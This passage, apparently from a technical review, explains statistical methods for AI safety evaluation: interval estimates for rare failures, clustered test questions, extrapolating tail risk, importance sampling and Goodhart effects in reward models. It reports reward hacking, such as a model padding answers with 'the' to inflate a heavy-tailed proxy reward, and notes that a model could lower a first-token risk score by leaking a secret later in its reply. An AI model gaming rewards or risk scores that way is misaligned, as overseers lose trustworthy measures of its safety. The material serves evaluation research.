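Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. If a fleet drives n miles without a failure, we can say with confidence C = 1 − R^n that its reliability per mile is at least R. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover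 that distance.

A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering the distance without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

These figures assume that the cars and the roads stay the same throughout. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one safety researcher agrees with Koopman that such assumptions are normally wrong. The researcher still finds the calculation useful, because a safety claim is certainly overoptimistic if the evidence for it would be too weak even under ideal conditions.

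The same researcher describes work on how much failure-free driving adds to what people could already claim. The prior matters a great deal for very low failure rates. Before any testing, a uniform prior gives only a one-in-a-million chance that the failure rate is below one in a million. A developer with good evidence from earlier models might instead choose a prior equivalent to 10,000 failure-free trials. After 100 more failure-free trials, the upper limit would be 0.03% instead of 3%, but it would depend almost entirely on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the data alone determine the error bars. They accept that an informative prior can give narrower intervals, but warn that the choice of prior may be arbitrary.

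### How often the usual interval misses

Bowyer and colleagues used simulated tests to measure coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests, and less often on smaller ones. Even with 100 questions, the intervals missed the true rate one and a half times as often as they should.

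The problem is more serious for safety tests than in the simulations, because failure rates in safety tests are often close to 0 and few of the simulated rates were close to 0 or 1. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of finding no failures. The usual interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so overall it contains the true rate only 63% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, this coverage falls to about 10%.

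For a single pass rate or failure rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Bayesian interval or one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's method keeps the unknown p in the standard error and accepts every p that satisfies

(r − p)² ≤ 1.96² · p(1 − p)/n

With no failures, this reduces to p ≤ 1.96²/(n + 1.96²), or 3.7% for 100 trials. The next table compares the methods. Its upper limits are higher than the one-sided 3% because its intervals are two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

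| Method | 0 failures in 100 | 1 failure in 100 | Coverage at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 0% to 0% | −1.0% to 3.0% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 92% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 92% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 98% |

Only the exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too conservative for general use, but in a safety test the guarantee may justify a slightly wider interval.

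### The case for the usual interval

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the usual interval for language model evaluations. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set, so the central limit theorem applies if there are many questions.

Much of Miller's advice is about comparing models. If two models answer the same questions, evaluators should analyse the difference on each question, because this removes much of the noise from some questions being harder than others. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions, so new evaluations should have at least 1,000. At that size, the choice of interval formula hardly matters for ordinary scores. For a model that passes 900 of 1,000 questions, Wilson's interval runs from 88.0% to 91.7%, almost the same as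 the usual one.

Bowyer and colleagues also accept the usual interval for large tests, but they deliberately give no minimum number of questions because it depends on the context. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large tests. For rare failures, the expected number of failures is a better guide than the number of questions. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 questions still has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and the usual interval's coverage is again only 63%. Kalra and Paddock use the Gaussian approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures.

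Later simulations by Arawjo partly support Bowyer and colleagues. Arawjo also recommends Wilson's interval for a single pass rate on 15 to 100 questions. But for comparing two models on the same questions, Arawjo found that the simpler Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian interval, which performed worse above about 125 questions.

Both papers advise against the bootstrap for small tests. Some practitioners still recommend it, including the job-search company Indeed in *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026). If a test finds no failures, every resample also has none, so the bootstrap gives an interval of 0% to 0%, just as the usual formula does.

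Many evaluators report no error bars. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

### Questions that share a source

All these formulas assume independent trials, but test questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds the covariances between questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

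Clustered standard errors need many groups to be reliable. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, neither the plain nor the clustered standard error gave the right coverage in small tests. A Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave the right coverage at every test size. The simulation favoured this method by generating the data from the same model, but the method also performed well when they changed the distribution of true success rates.

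Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a similar problem with real answers from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that turns each problem into a template with many variants. Qiu compared tests that used one variant from each of 100 templates with tests that used 10 variants from each of 10 templates. The standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points, but the usual interval stayed about as wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates reached only 85%, because 10 templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ.

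The loss of information depends on the correlation ρ between the scores of variants from the same template. With m variants per template, the variance of the average is larger than for independent questions by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ was about 0.74, so with 10 variants the factor is 7.7, and 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. Qiu estimated ρ from a separate set of questions and widened the intervals by the square root of this factor, which raised their coverage on the grouped tests to between 93% and 98%. Grouping is sometimes less harmful. In SWE-bench Verified, which contains coding tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.04.

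Suppose a safety test uses 10 variants of each of 10 attack templates, and the model resists all 100 attacks. If the variants of a template always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 10 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% instead of 3%. When no attack succeeds, both the ordinary and clustered standard errors are zero, so the evaluator can't detect this correlation and would have to estimate it from another test in which some attacks succeeded.

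### Frequency and severity

A failure rate counts every failure equally, whether the model was rude or helped someone build a weapon. Suppose a model fails 10 of 1,000 test questions, and all 10 failures are mild. Wilson's interval for the overall rate runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, which is fairly precise. There were no severe failures in the test, but their true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million queries. If a severe failure does 10,000 times as much harm as a mild one, the harm from a million queries could equal that of 10,000 mild failures or 30 million.

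Evaluators can calculate a separate limit for each level of severity, but the limits for the worst levels will usually depend on counts of zero, so other evidence matters more there. In its 2026 system card (a report on a model's capabilities and safety tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, rather than a change in an average failure rate.

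An average can also hide who bears the risk. In the same discussion of self-driving cars, Koopman argues that safety depends on how risk is concentrated as well as on the net failure rate. For example, a fleet could cause fewer deaths than human drivers overall but kill more pedestrians.

### Test questions and real use

NIST's February 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions they were drawn from. The usual error bars are valid for the wider population but too wide for the fixed set. Neither accuracy figure gives the failure rate in real use unless users ask the same mix of questions.

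Safety tests often deliberately use a very different mix of prompts from ordinary use. The *GPT-5.6* system card says that OpenAI built some tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI also ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. For both reasons, the measured rates probably overstate how often ordinary users would see failures.

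If evaluators know how common each kind of request is in real use, they can reweight the results. Suppose half the requests in a test are hard and half are ordinary. The model fails on 4% of the hard ones and 0.01% of the ordinary ones, so its failure rate on the test is about 2%. If only one real request in 10,000 is hard, the failure rate in use is about 0.01%, roughly 200 times lower.

Reweighting can't help with requests that are missing from the test. If one real request in 10,000 is of a kind that nobody tested, the overall failure rate could be as high as one in 10,000, even after 3 million clean trials on everything else. Testing on samples of real traffic reduces this gap, but past traffic doesn't include attacks that nobody has invented yet. *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, welcomes OpenAI's greater attention to real traffic.

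Attackers also choose their requests, so an average over typical requests may be a poor measure of the risk they pose. A failure rate of one in 1,000 could mean that every request has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a failure, or that one request in 1,000 always causes a failure and the rest never do. If a test uses each request only once, both cases produce the same distribution of results and the same intervals. But in the second case, someone who finds a request that causes a failure can reuse it and share it with others. Repeating each request many times would distinguish the two cases, but only for requests in the test. The worst request among a billion is almost certainly not in the test, so estimating its failure probability requires the kind of extrapolation that Jones and colleagues attempt.

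## How can failures too rare for the test set be estimated?

To estimate the probability of failures that never occur in a test, evaluators can extrapolate from near misses, or sample inputs where failures are common and correct for the changed sampling. Both approaches have outperformed a Gaussian fit in direct comparisons. Neither works for kinds of input missing from the evaluators' samples.

### Extrapolating from near misses

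A model that refuses 1,000 harmful requests gives 1,000 identical results, but some of those refusals were closer calls than others. One request might produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and another once in a million. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, the score is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1%, 0.4 for 50% and 2.3 for 90%. It can be any real number, so any forecasted score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

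The method assumes that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, one of the three families of extreme value theory. For high enough scores, the logarithm of the survival function is then close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives −(log n + b)/a as the score that one query in n exceeds. Since a is negative, the forecast rises linearly with log n.

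Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a fitted line with a = −4.6 and b = −11.5. The line passes through a score of −1.5 at the one-in-100 level and −1.0 at the one-in-1,000 level, and each further tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by 0.5.

| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
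| 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 37% |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 55% |

The riskiest query in this test has roughly a 7% chance of producing the behaviour, but a set of 100,000 queries is forecast to include one with a 37% chance.

### A direct test against a Gaussian

Jones and colleagues compared the straight line with a Gaussian fitted to the same scores. The Gaussian method uses the mean and standard deviation of all the test scores to calculate the expected maximum of n draws.

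The main experiments used automatically generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, p was usually the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. The table gives average absolute errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of 10.

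| Quantity | Straight line | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Riskiest query: error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Frequency of high-risk queries: error | about 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer: error (tests of 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the riskiest query, the line was typically off by a factor of about 50 and the Gaussian by a factor of about 250. Neither is precise, but the line overestimates the risk more often than the Gaussian does. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time.

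The gap is far wider for frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. This is because a Gaussian survival function falls very steeply in the tail. Suppose the scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A Gaussian puts the one-in-100,000 score 4.26 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.4%. If the true score at that level is 6 standard deviations above the mean, the probability is 3.6%, so the Gaussian estimate is about 10 times too low. But the Gaussian puts only one query in a billion beyond 6 standard deviations, when the true figure is one in 100,000, so its estimate of the frequency is 10,000 times too low.

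The Gaussian's frequency error grew from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, while the line's error fell slightly. This is probably because Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only for behaviours too rare to be expected even once in the test, so a larger test meant forecasting rarer behaviours.

The last row of the table concerns many small risks added together. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99%. A forecast for the riskiest query alone would miss this combined risk.

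The line assumes an exponential tail and is fitted only to the ten highest scores, whereas the Gaussian fit depends mostly on ordinary scores. The results therefore don't show how much of the Gaussian's error comes from its shape and how much from fitting it to the wrong part of the data.

In another experiment, 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) set the model up as an assistant for various jobs. The model then answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The frequency errors again differed widely, at 1.05 orders of magnitude for the line and 4.10 for the Gaussian. For the single riskiest prompt, both methods were accurate, with errors of 0.06 and 0.12. When each score combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

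Jones and colleagues also checked that the method works for sampled answers, not only for the probability of a fixed sentence. On a smaller set of queries, the average error for the riskiest query was 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, none of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and the test and deployment queries always came from the same source. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by six orders of magnitude, and real users' requests change over time.

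### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can measure a small elicitation probability with far fewer answers, by drawing them from a second distribution in which harmful answers are common. Let P(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, Q(x) the probability of x under the second distribution, and h(x) equal to 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. With k answers drawn from Q, the estimate is

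(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

The weight P/Q exactly offsets the change in how often each answer appears. The estimate is therefore right on average, as long as Q can produce every harmful answer that P can. Language models suit this method because they assign a probability to every token, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the weights.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and that half the answers under Q are harmful, with the different harmful answers in the same proportions to one another as under the model. Each harmful answer has weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 contains about 500 of them, so the estimate is about 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 0.0001. Its standard error is about 3% of the true value. Plain sampling would need 10 million answers for the same precision.

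A poor choice of Q can make the estimate badly wrong without any warning. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, each with probability 0.00005 under P, and Q produces the first kind half the time but the second only once in a million draws. In a sample of 1,000 answers from Q, there is about a 99.9% chance that the second kind doesn't appear. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value, and its small standard error makes it look reliable. If one answer of the second kind does appear, it has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 0.05, which is 500 times the true value. The estimate is still correct on average over many samples, but an evaluator normally has only one.

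### Sampling or fitting?

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with fitted distributions on a problem where they could find the true probabilities. They took three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. Only the input is random, because the model always outputs its top choice.

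The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each of eight artificial kinds, such as random English words. They then selected 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for plain counting to find most of these tokens even once.

The Gaussian method uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. It measures how far the target token's logit falls below the highest one, then uses the mean and standard deviation of this gap to estimate how often the gap closes. Even after Wu and Hilton tuned four constants in the formula to the known answers, the method did barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen probability.

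A second fitting method did better. It splits the model's internal state before the final step into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs each observed first part with every observed second part. This creates 4.3 billion artificial states from 65,000 real ones. The method doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution, but it treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

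Two versions of importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, and this can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. It isn't feasible to find an input that gives a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that string's probability, one in 2^256. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that use a model's internal workings, even though these have performed worse so far.

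Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and judged importance sampling less favourably. For the rarest tokens, it often found no examples and estimated the probability as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for a zero, so they had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers, which nobody would have in a real safety test.

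Parulekar and Liu instead score the estimates with a rule that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also propose a method that reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one state in ten survives each of six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million, although each stage only requires estimating a probability of one in ten.

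The best method depended on the penalty. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat the others on two of the three models and tied with the recombination method on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method beat the staged one, because its estimates tend to be too high. Wu and Hilton's original rule also penalizes underestimates more, giving a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high.

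The staged method needs a distribution for the internal states, so it also tests the Gaussian approximation. In matched tuning runs, the Gaussian version's loss was a median of about five times that of a Student-t version. Even the Student-t fitted some tails poorly, and Parulekar and Liu attribute several severe underestimates to this poor fit.

All these results concern single tokens from very small models, not longer outputs such as a harmful plan or working malicious code. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies related sampling methods to whole texts.

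### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied complete answers to harmful requests. They gave five small open-weight models 313 requests from a standard benchmark, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. In a typical evaluation, each model answers once, choosing its most likely token at every step. Angell and colleagues also randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

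| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The extra samples also changed the models' safety rankings. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe after 1,000.

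Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and with so many answers, even a very accurate judge can distort the count. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would report a harmful answer to 63% of requests even for a model that never gave one. The judge's error rate was probably well below that, at least on Olmo-3-7B's answers, because the figure for that model was low. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes are a source of error.

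They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request using importance sampling, with a modified version of each model as the second distribution. The estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

This check covers only probabilities that 10,000 plain samples can measure. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of about five in a trillion, and no practical number of plain samples could confirm them. The comparison also left out requests whose plain samples contained no harmful answer, and importance sampling matters most for those requests.

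Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the rewording most likely to produce one. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will answer harmfully when millions of people ask the same thing in their own words.

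To deal with this, they estimate the risk over a whole population of queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted results for the other 70% well. This was a mild test because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split would put different wordings of almost every request in both groups. Estimates for a larger deployment, or one with new kinds of request, would still require extrapolation.

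### Why the forecasts can fail

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the straight-line method on real users' chatbot prompts that the dataset marks as toxic. The elicitation probability was the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tried eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all of them at some deployment sizes.

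With tests of 44 prompts, the true probability for the riskiest prompt was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. These ratios are for the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst, and 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test Jones and colleagues used. Even so, the errors are serious, and they underestimate the risk.

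Schwarzer and Niekum tried five risk scores, including the length of a reply and its toxicity. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five. For the offensive-word score, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000, though each deployment was ten times the size of its test. A developer can't just add a fixed safety margin if the direction of the error depends on the score and the size of the test.

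Schwarzer and Niekum explain these differences by splitting the forecast's error into parts:

error = noise + curvature − missing kind + remainder

The ten highest scores in a test vary by chance, as does the highest score in deployment. This noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, but its average isn't zero. The usual fitting procedure treats the top test scores as slightly more common than they are on average, which makes the forecast rise too quickly. For an exponential tail and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast is about right for a deployment 460 times the size of the test. A different rule for estimating how common the top scores are can remove this bias, but not the random variation.

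The forecast is too high if the scores have a lighter tail than the exponential, and too low if they have a heavier one. For Gaussian scores, a straight line that matches the tail at the one-in-1,000 level reaches 7.2 standard deviations at the one-in-a-billion level, where the true value is 6.0, so it overestimates the risk. The forecast is also too high if the scores approach an upper limit beyond the range of the test. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect this caused several of the overestimates.

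Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 queries will probably contain none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the ordinary queries, and the worst result in deployment can lie far above it.

The remainder is small for tails such as the exponential and lognormal, but not for Pareto tails or for scores with an upper limit.

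A better formula, such as a generalised Pareto distribution, can reduce the curvature error by following a tail that bends away from the line. But no formula can correct for a kind of input missing from the test, because the test contains no information about it. Two models might behave identically on ordinary queries while only one of them fails on the rare kind. A test without any rare queries would give both models the same scores, so every formula would produce the same forecast for both, and that forecast would be wrong for at least one.

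Checking that the test resembles real use overall doesn't solve this either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the test and deployment distributions can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their worst scores are arbitrarily far apart. Their example adds a dangerous kind of query that makes up a fraction 2/N of the distribution, where N is the number of queries in deployment. This hardly affects the divergence but is enough to determine the worst score.

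Importance sampling can reveal a rare kind of input if the search reaches it. Schwarzer and Niekum object that the method deliberately causes many failures, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. The objection is stronger for an AI agent with access to real systems than for a chatbot whose answers go only to a judge.

### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the formula. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far its forecasts are from the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

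A model could also become more predictable by failing more often, because frequent failures are easy to forecast. This happened in one experiment, where the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score.

In the main language-model experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so a typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, became about eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training, a forecast correction learned from earlier errors, and the two combined each reduced the squared error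 by a factor of less than 6. In a harder version of the game, the training also improved forecasts made by methods it had never used, including a generalised Pareto fit, so its benefit was not limited to one formula.

The advantage was smaller in a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid rare traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training for higher reward. The new training did better only after both received a learned correction, which raised the factors to 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

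The first attempts on real toxic prompts improved the forecasts but broke the models' replies, many of which became strings of asterisks. The penalty meant to keep the models close to their original behaviour applied at the wrong point in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence for the method. They then tried a version designed to change the models as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

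Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could lower it by revealing the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. The trained models never revealed it. By the rule of three, a trained model could still reveal the password in up to about 0.04% of replies, and possibly more if the sampled replies were not independent.

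The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and they tested it only on the kinds of input used in training. The method also needs a large set of scored inputs that already includes the rare, dangerous kind. A developer who has such a set could add those inputs to the test instead. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the training to be most useful when developers need many forecasts from small tests, such as forecasts for each new group of tasks after release.

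## When does error in a reward signal make optimisation backfire?

Optimisation backfires when the highest scores come mostly from error instead of quality. Heavy-tailed error can cause this even if it is independent of quality. Light-tailed error can also cause it if bad answers have larger errors than good ones.

As before, U = V + X, where U is the proxy reward, V the true value and X the error. The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

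### Why a KL penalty can fail

Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual KL penalty can give no protection at all if the error is heavy-tailed. Start from a heavy-tailed reward with a mean of 0 and survival function S, and choose a high threshold t and a target c. Raise the probability of a reward above t from S(t) to c/t, and scale down everything below t to make room. Every reward above t is worth at least t, so for a high threshold the mean rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most

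(c/t) · ln(1/S(t))

For a heavy-tailed distribution, S(t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for any positive a. Then ln(1/S(t)) is less than at, so the divergence is less than ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence shrinks to 0 as t grows, while the mean still rises by about c, and c can be any number. For an exponential distribution, ln(1/S(t)) is λt, so the bound stays at cλ however high the threshold t is.

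A Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and minimum 1 has a mean of 2, and a reward above 10,000 has a probability of one in 100 million. Raising that probability to 0.001 requires a KL divergence of about 0.001 · ln(100,000) − 0.001, or 0.0105 nats, from the original distribution. Rewards above 10,000 average 20,000, so the mean rises from 2 to about 22. The most efficient way to raise a Gaussian's mean is to shift the whole curve, and a shift of d standard deviations produces a KL divergence of d²/2 nats. A divergence of 0.0105 nats therefore raises the Gaussian's mean by at most 0.145 standard deviations.

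| Threshold | New probability above it | Cost in nats | New Pareto mean | Largest rise in a Gaussian's mean for that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0105 | 22 | 0.145 standard deviations |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 202 | 0.059 standard deviations |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00024 | 2,002 | 0.022 standard deviations |

The argument carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. Raising the probability of the highest-scoring texts gives a valid language model, and the penalty is just as small. Nearly all the model's answers are the same as before, so the average of V hardly changes if V is light-tailed. The proxy reward grows without limit, but the true value ends up no higher than it was before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, which overstates the result because the true value doesn't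 collapse.

The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the divergence grow very large, in which case the true value might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Once a rare exploit supplies most of the reward, making it slightly more extreme raises the reward more than any improvement in ordinary answers would, so the training objective favours using the limited divergence on the exploit.

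Heavy-tailed error in the reward made optimisation backfire in an experiment with a language model of about a billion parameters. The researchers used a reward model's score to represent true value, then created a proxy reward by adding an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Early in training the model wrote reasonable text. Later it filled its answers with "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion even though the training method adjusted a penalty to keep divergence from the original model near a target. The heavy tail was artificial, and the researchers note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

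### What light-tailed error guarantees

If the reward is light-tailed, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited rise in the mean reward, and that rise shrinks to 0 as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues also give a more encouraging theorem, which assumes that V and X are independent and both light-tailed, that V has no upper limit, and that U has a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, the optimal model's average true value grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty towards 0.

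The same contrast appears if developers keep only answers that score above some threshold. If V and X are independent Gaussians with standard deviations of 2 and 1, V accounts on average for four fifths of a high score, because a high total most probably comes from both terms being fairly large. With heavy tails, it most probably comes from one term being very large. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, that term is almost always the error, and the average value of the selected answers returns to the average for all answers.

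In a simulation with these standard deviations, Kwa and colleagues generated up to 65,536 random pairs of value and error and selected the pair with the highest total. With Gaussian error, the selected pair's value kept rising with the number of pairs. With lognormal or Student-t error, it rose and then fell, and in five of the six combinations the decline began at around 100 or 1,000 pairs. The researchers chose these distributions, so the simulation confirms the mathematics but is not evidence about real reward models.

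A high correlation between the proxy and the goal gives little protection from heavy-tailed error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9, narrowing the choice to fewer than about the top half of candidates may already be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely choosing from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Gaussian error produces only a very weak form, while error with a power-law tail heavier than the goal's can produce the strong form.

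### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one called Starling with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores looked roughly Gaussian, and so did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a Gaussian, but the plots and the Hill estimator didn't settle whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense.

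Samples of this size contain nothing rarer than about one in 30,000, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored only about 2.2, and the chatbot would have almost no chance of producing it. Making the chatbot give that answer 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Restricting the chatbot to the top-scoring 1 in 600,000 of its own answers would require the same number of nats and raise the reward far more.

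These results suggest that the error is light-tailed, since a heavy-tailed error would normally make the total heavy-tailed too. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and both models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

If the error is light-tailed, the theorem implies that more optimisation should keep helping. But earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI found that optimising too hard against small reward models lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because error and value aren't independent. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

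### When error depends on quality

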